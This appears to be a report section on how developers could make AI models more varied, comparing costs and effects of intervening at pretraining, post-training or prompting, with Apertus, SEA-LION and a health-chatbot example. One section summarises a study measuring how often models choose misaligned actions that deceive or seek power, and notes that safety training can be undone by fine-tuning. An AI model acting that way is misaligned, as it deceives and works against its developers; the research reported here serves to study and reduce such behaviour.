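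Variants can differ more from the original model when the developer releases more than the finished weights. With the weights alone, others can change a model but can't undo the choices made about its training data. The Apertus team also published its data recipes, code and intermediate versions from pretraining, so another group could resume from an earlier point with different text, or train from scratch without a source it objected to. Few groups could afford to train from scratch, but continuing from an intermediate version would cost much less.

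### Policies to encourage variety

Governments can change several of these incentives, and Switzerland has already tried doing so with public compute. Its Alps supercomputer, with 10,752 GPUs, let academics pretrain Apertus, a model they didn't have to sell, so they could put legal compliance and rare languages ahead of benchmark scores. One objection is that countries would duplicate each other's work. If ten countries each repeated the Apertus run, they would use about 60 million GPU-hours and 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity in total, much of it on the same English web pages. They could build on one public base model instead, but all their models would then inherit its faults. For its July 2026 update, the Swiss team continued training its existing models rather than starting again, and trained the larger one on 2 trillion more tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from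 Switzerland* (2026).

Data trusts would address developers' reliance on the same corpora. A data trust is an organisation that holds text on behalf of the people who produced it and sets the terms for its use. It could supply text that isn't on the open web and give communities a say in how developers use their text. If each trust signed an exclusive deal with one company, though, public and small developers would have less to train on. Shi and colleagues' method could help, because it lets owners contribute an expert module trained on their text without handing over the text itself.

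Public bodies could also buy from several suppliers, but models with different brand names can be closely related, as SEA-LION v4.8 and Nemotron 3 are. An agency would need to ask which base and teacher models were used, and compare the models' errors directly. It might also have to accept a weaker model. Apertus's first release scored 69.6% on MMLU and 30.8% on a set of competition maths problems, while Llama 3.3 scored 87.5% and 60.3%. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The lower scores may not matter to a translation office, but they would to someone who needed help with difficult mathematics.

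Interoperability, meaning common formats and interfaces that let customers replace one model with another, makes it cheaper to try a small supplier. It also helps everyone move to whichever model tops the rankings, so on its own it could make the models in use more alike. The case for it is stronger as a remedy for fragmentation, in which each national project has its own tools and none attracts enough outside developers to maintain them.

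More developers would also mean more work for regulators. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can undo an open model's safety training by training it further. The pretraining data for their model, Apertus, covered 1,811 languages, but their main multilingual safety test covered only 12. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, Apertus scored 31.9, compared with 38.8 for Llama 3.3 and 10.6 for Qwen 2.5. Lower scores are safer. Public ownership evidently doesn't determine how safe a model is, so regulators would have to inspect public models as well.

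### Who has the authority to choose values

More developers would also mean more people choosing values on behalf of others. Kasirzadeh argues in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* that no single way of implementing pluralism is correct, so someone needs legitimate authority to choose one. Kasirzadeh also warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial gestures towards pluralism hide an approach that promotes a single set of values.

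Apertus's developers drafted its eleven principles, which they called the Swiss AI Charter, themselves, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality and federalism, and then ran the survey. On average, 97% of respondents who took a side agreed with a given principle. But approval of a general principle doesn't settle what a neutral answer about abortion should contain. In training, Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B made much of that judgement by rating answers to about 73,000 contested prompts from 1 to 9 for adherence to the charter. The same model had sorted most of the prompts into contested and uncontested. Its sorting matched human labels 73% of the time, and the human labellers agreed unanimously on only 52% of prompts. The developers plan to open the charter to revision by other institutions and communities.

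SEA-LION raises a different problem of authority, because one country's programme makes models for people in several others. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded at least one recent version, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*. Pereira says linguists and native speakers, whom he calls "culture owners", contribute data and check the models' output. Their help can make a model more accurate about Myanmar or Thailand, but it doesn't give people there a formal say in the programme. AI Singapore also works with local partners on "offspring models" for less widely written languages, which could let people closer to the speakers make some of the choices.

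Kasirzadeh proposes publishing "value cards" that cover the values a system implements and the authority behind them. A card for Apertus would need to name the drafters of the charter, the people they consulted, and the Alibaba model that applied it.

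## Costs and benefits of acting early or late

Training Apertus from scratch took about 6 million GPU-hours, roughly a thousand times as many as adapting NVIDIA's model to make SEA-LION v4.8. That difference is a strong reason to introduce diversity late in training, unless early training has effects that later training can't change.

### What several variants cost

Suppose a developer wants *k* variants of a model that share the first part of their training. If the shared part is a fraction *s* of one full run, the developer does it once and then trains the remaining 1 − *s* separately for each variant. Measured in full runs, the total cost is

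*s* + *k*(1 − *s*) = 1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *s*).

Each variant after the first adds 1 − *s* of a run, as the right-hand side shows. The table gives the cost of five variants in units of the main Apertus run.

| Branch point | Cost in full runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (*s* = 0) | 5 | 30 million |
| After 90% of training (*s* = 0.9) | 1.4 | 8.4 million |
| After 99% of training (*s* = 0.99) | 1.04 | 6.24 million |

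Sharing the first 90% saves 3.6 runs, and moving the branch point to 99% saves only another 0.36. A developer who pays for everything can therefore afford to branch somewhat earlier if that brings a benefit. By contrast, someone who downloads an open base model pays only *k*(1 − *s*), because another organisation has paid for the shared part. This is half a run at 90% and a twentieth of a run at 99%.

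The base model sometimes accounts for less than 99% of the work. The larger Olmo 3 Think model took 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training, so *s* is about 0.84 if days are a fair measure of cost. Five such variants would cost about 1.6 times as much as one full run. The formula also leaves out data collection and safety testing, and each variant needs its own round of testing however much training it shares with the others.

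Developers can also branch in stages. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* reports further gains from training experts in several rounds that follow the family tree of languages. If nine languages in three families share the first 80% of training, each family shares the next 10%, and each language trains separately for the last 10%, the total is 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.0 full training runs. Branching straight into nine languages at 80% would take 2.6.

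### When identical copies stop drifting apart

Two copies of a model that train on the same data can still end up different, because chance affects the order of the examples. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point in training after which this stops mattering much. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. Then they blended the two sets of final weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, in varying proportions,

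α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂,

and measured the error of each blend. If some blend does much worse than the two copies, the copies have reached separate solutions. If no blend does more than about two percentage points worse, Frankle and colleagues treat the two as versions of one solution.

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, the copies of every network except the smallest reached separate solutions, and some blends of them did no better than guessing. Copies reached the same solution if they separated after 1.5% of training for one small network and 3% for another, or after 16% and 20% for two larger ones. For the small networks, Frankle and colleagues also gave the copies a full-length run after the split and got the same result, so the copies had not simply run out of time to diverge.

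In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern. Extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but the effect faded rapidly as training went on.

A developer who relies on chance to make models differ therefore has to branch early, when little of the training has been shared. If five variants share the first 20% of training (*s* = 0.2), they take as much compute as 4.2 full runs, instead of five. However, Frankle and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and two versions of the same solution can still classify individual images differently.

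### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly compared language models whose chance differences arose early, in pretraining, with ones whose differences arose late, in fine-tuning. They pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

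The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on unfamiliar text, especially between models from different pretraining runs. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to score each other's choices too highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues formed panels of five reward models. A language model wrote many summaries of each Reddit post, and the researchers selected the one with the highest average score from the panel. They then used a larger reward model to test whether that summary was better than an ordinary one from the same language model.

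| Who picked the summary | Picks judged better than an ordinary summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The panel with shared pretraining gained 2.0 points, while the other panel gained 4.7 at five times the pretraining cost. Whether the extra 2.7 points justify four more pretraining runs depends on how serious the consequences of a bad choice would be.

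The judge was trained on the same preference data as the panels, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, also favoured the panels with different pretraining seeds for summaries. For dialogue replies picked from a set of samples, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of panel. No pretraining run got through the whole corpus, and the seed determined which part each run used, so some of the advantage may come from training on different text.

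Even the most varied panels had faults that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to train a chatbot, about half of its replies were lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every panel member had been trained on the same preference data and rewarded lists and longer summaries, so averaging their scores did not discourage either.

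Base models from different companies differ by more than their random seeds. Christian and colleagues found the contrast between Llama's and Gemma's values in all 21 pairings of models they compared, and it mostly grew with model size. They also trained their own reward models on different sources and amounts of preference data, and call the inherited difference "surprisingly durable". Five variants built on one of these bases probably all start with the same leaning, and ordinary preference training may not remove it.

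### How much training experts should share

Differences in training text can be introduced much later than chance differences, which have to come early. Li and colleagues trained a common model, then branched it into experts that each trained on a separate kind of text. They varied how much of a fixed computing budget went into the shared stage before branching. Predictions were best when the shared stage took about 40 to 60% of the budget, but they changed little between 20 and 80%. Even a 10% share was much better than no shared stage.

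These percentages aren't values of *s*, because eight experts divided the rest of the budget between them. If the shared stage takes half the budget, each expert gets only a sixteenth for its own training, so 89% of the training behind any one expert is shared. In general, if the shared stage takes a fraction *f* of the budget,

*s* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

The best range of 40 to 60% therefore corresponds to values of *s* from about 0.84 to 0.92. By this measure, the best branch point was fairly late, and a developer could get most of the savings in the first table without losing accuracy.

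Models seem to learn skills in the shared stage that carry over to new material. The best share of the budget for this stage was 20 to 50% on the kinds of text the experts had trained on, and 50 to 80% on other kinds. The shared stage also determines whether developers can later merge the experts by averaging their weights. Averaging experts that had no shared training produced a useless model, even though they had started from identical random weights.

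Even when Li and colleagues used only JavaScript code in the shared stage, the resulting experts predicted text slightly better than a standard model trained with the same computation. Including all eight kinds of text improved the predictions further but made the experts harder to separate. When Li and colleagues removed an expert, perplexity on its kind of text rose by 9.4 points if the shared stage had included all eight kinds, and by 13.6 if it had included only JavaScript. The smaller rise means that the remaining experts retained some ability to predict the removed expert's kind of text.

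These were small models from 2022, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether the legal expert and the Reddit expert would give different opinions on compulsory voting.

### Preferences in pretraining

Acting early would be more attractive if its effects lasted longer. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran one of the first careful comparisons. In their most successful method, a program scores every sentence in the corpus, for example for how offensive it is, and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from both kinds of sentence and how to tell them apart. When people use the model, the text begins with the "good" marker, so the model continues in that style.

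With this method, the average toxicity score of a small model's writing fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues then gave other models ordinary pretraining and introduced the preferences only for the last 50% or 10% of training. On a score for leaking personal information, where lower is better, the model trained with the preferences throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the last 50% and 0.0023 for the last 10%. It also resisted attack better, taking ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts to leak as much as a model given the preferences late did after one round.

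Korbak and colleagues conclude that training a model well from the start is better than training bad habits out of it later, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The models treated late were also trained on only a half or a tenth as much scored text, so they may have done worse because of the smaller amount rather than the timing.

The method slightly reduced diversity, since the treated models used a narrower range of words. But it may be useful for pluralism if the markers indicate a text's source instead of its quality, which Korbak and colleagues did not try.

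### Adding documents throughout pretraining or only at the end

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested early treatment on larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, to see whether writing about AI in the corpus affects how a model behaves when it answers as an AI. Their test puts the model in a situation such as designing its own successor and offers two actions. One follows the developers' intentions, and the other, which they call misaligned, serves the AI's own goals by deception or by gaining power.

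An ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Tice and colleagues trained another model on the same corpus plus millions of machine-written documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the text. This model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. On questions that none of the added documents were written for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

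Much of this effect persisted after later training. Both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the treated model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the untreated model.

For anyone planning several variants, the most useful result comes from another model Tice and colleagues made, which received the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of base training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received documents throughout, and it had seen about a tenth as many of them. They describe this stage as the last 1% of base training, but it was 1 billion tokens after 550 billion, which is under 0.2%. Five variants that shared the first 550 billion tokens and each had their own final billion would together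 take only about 1.007 times the compute of one base training run.

So adding text late in pretraining may give most of the benefit of adding it throughout, but the evidence is limited. Tice and colleagues trained each kind of model only once, since a run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, and their test, a choice between two actions, is very different from real behaviour. The models trained on the added text also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. Above all, the documents promoted one kind of conduct, and nobody has shown that a billion tokens from a particular community would shift a model's opinions as effectively.

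A second comparison suggests that the best time depends on how people will use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same safety measures and data but started the measures after 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20 to 60% often produced the most robust models, most clearly after further, harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers instead steered the model towards safe text as it wrote, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better.

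### What later training undoes

Post-training can reverse the effect of an earlier intervention. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents in which AI systems behave badly, which raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. But after the same post-training as the other models, it made fewer such choices than the untreated model. One explanation they offer is that post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model has seen often.

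The model trained on good examples got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, and their tests, which dealt with deception and power. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes a compatible conjecture that a tendency from pretraining may persist when nothing in post-training selects against it. If so, a developer could predict which tendencies will last by checking what the post-training data leave out.

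Other results are broadly consistent with this. Liu and colleagues brought strongly partisan models back to an even balance with one more round of supervised fine-tuning on opinion questions. But the difference between Llama and Gemma remained after preference training that was mostly about other things.

Pretrained behaviour can also resist change. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work on "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to this behaviour after further training, which may be stronger in larger models. But developers have found that fine-tuning a well-behaved model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated matters. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent this.

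A developer who adds a community's views early should also check the later data on the same subjects. If the fine-tuning examples give one standard answer to every question about abortion, users will probably not see the variety in the corpus.

### Different answers in the same categories

More varied answers may not solve a problem that Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls "ontological flattening". It happens when a system turns a contested, local meaning into a fixed category, loses the disagreement, and gives the people affected no way to change the category. For example, a model can give several opinions on whether a street is safe while all of them rely on the same idea of safety, perhaps one based on what a camera can see.

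One project set out to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Over two years, participants proposed 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including comfort, safety and accessibility. People then made 37,710 comparisons between images. To train the model with DPO, the researchers used majority voting to turn these judgements into pairs with a winner and a loser. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but often had no preference. A neutral vote might mean that both images were fine, that a picture couldn't show what mattered, or that people disagreed about what mattered, and the training pairs couldn't record any of these reasons.

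In another of Mushkani's examples, 12 people labelled 100 street scenes. On some questions, they agreed with each other less than they would have by chance. Scoring a model against a "correct" label makes little sense on those questions, but a benchmark includes one anyway because its scoring requires it.

Sampling and prompting can address only part of this argument. They can bring out other categories if the base model has learned them, as Haghighi and colleagues tried to do with their pictures of trees. If a community has never written about its streets in its own terms, or if the corpus doesn't include that writing, no prompt can reliably supply those terms. More text from the community would help, but it would have to be added during pretraining, even if late in it.

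But in Mushkani's own example of public spaces, the narrowing happened late, when researchers chose six criteria and converted votes into pairs. Redoing that step takes little computation. Mushkani suggests both training a separate reward for each criterion and keeping the neutral votes as part of the target. The argument therefore gives only weak support for training from scratch, and much stronger support for consulting people before anyone fixes the labels. It also implies that those people should have a right to get the categories changed later, which no stage of training can provide.

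Fixed categories are often necessary, too. An ambulance service, for example, needs one definition of a cardiac arrest. Mushkani accepts fixed categories if the system has a limited scope, its makers explain their choices and record dissent, and people can appeal. The three examples all concern images of cities, and Mushkani presents the proposed auditing method as a framework that still needs validation.

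### Advice for three communities

Suppose a city's health service wants a chatbot to advise people with diabetes and is particularly concerned about three communities. In one, many people fast during Ramadan. Another speaks a language with little text on the web. People in the third move for seasonal work and have no fixed address.

Everyone must get the same advice about which symptoms call for an ambulance, but advice about when to eat, how to keep insulin cool without a refrigerator, and where to get a prescription renewed should vary.

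Training three models from scratch on the scale of Apertus would take 18 million GPU-hours. Adapting an open base model three times, at 1% of a full run each, would take 180,000. Using one model with three sets of standing instructions would need no training. The service could make different choices for different communities.

The base model has probably learned a good deal about diabetes and Ramadan, and the difficulty is getting it to bring up fasting at the right time. Standing instructions and a set of doctor-approved documents might be enough. If not, the service could fine-tune the model on examples that doctors and members of the community have checked. The service should ask users whether they fast rather than guess from their names, because guesses would be wrong about many people and a mistake about when someone eats could be dangerous.

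Instructions can't teach a model a language it barely knows. The service would need to pretrain the model further on text in that language, much as AI Singapore did for Burmese, and have native speakers check the results. If too little text exists, an interpreter would be safer than a chatbot that writes the language fluently but gets things wrong.

The seasonal workers' problem is closer to the one Mushkani describes. The service's records may be set up as if every patient had an address and a regular clinic, and may list someone who moved away as having "missed appointments". A chatbot trained on those records could address the workers politely and still treat them as unreliable patients. The service would have to ask the workers which categories are wrong before it wrote any training examples. This would take staff time and travel money, but hardly any computation.

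All three versions would share a base model, so they would probably share many of its mistakes. If the base is wrong about how two drugs interact, all three may give the same wrong advice, and their agreement would not show that the advice is right. Panels of reward models that shared pretraining had a milder form of this weakness. Pretraining a second model just to catch such errors would be a poor use of a health budget. The service could instead check doses and interactions against an official drug database, and test a model with a different base to see whether it makes different mistakes.

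### The stages compared

The costs in the table below are rough and come mainly from the formula and examples above. The experiments didn't measure who can act or ease of checking, so those two columns are judgements based on how each stage works.

| Stage | Cost of one more variant | Depth of difference | Reversibility | Who can act | Ease of checking | Risk that a later stage erases the effect |
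|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on different text | Up to a full run | Languages, knowledge, errors and some values | Low: may need a new run | Large companies and public projects | Hard: few developers publish their corpus | Moderate: fine-tuning can replace opinions more easily than it can fill gaps in knowledge |
| A new seed or architecture | Up to a full run | Some errors, but no chosen values | Low: needs a new run | Large companies and public projects | Easy where answers are known | Fairly low for errors: seed differences survived fine-tuning in reward models |
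| Late pretraining or separate experts | From under 1% of a run to half or more | Languages, subjects and some conduct | Moderate: developers can return to an earlier version or remove an expert | Groups with open weights and a good deal of computing power | Moderate: compare with the version before | Moderate: depends on what post-training covers |
| Post-training | From under 1% of a run to about a sixth | Opinions, tone and range of answers | Fairly high: start again from the base | Companies, universities and some community groups | Moderate: needs tests on topics outside the training data | Moderate: another round can rebalance opinions |
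| Sampling, prompts and steering | Almost nothing | Only what the model can already produce | Complete | Product makers and users; steering needs access to the network | Easy: compare answers with and without the change | High: a long conversation or a new model version can undo it |
| Choosing among finished models | Price of the model and of testing it | Depends on which bases and teachers the models share | High: change supplier | Buyers and regulators | Moderate: needs a comparison of errors | Moderate: suppliers may later move to the same base |
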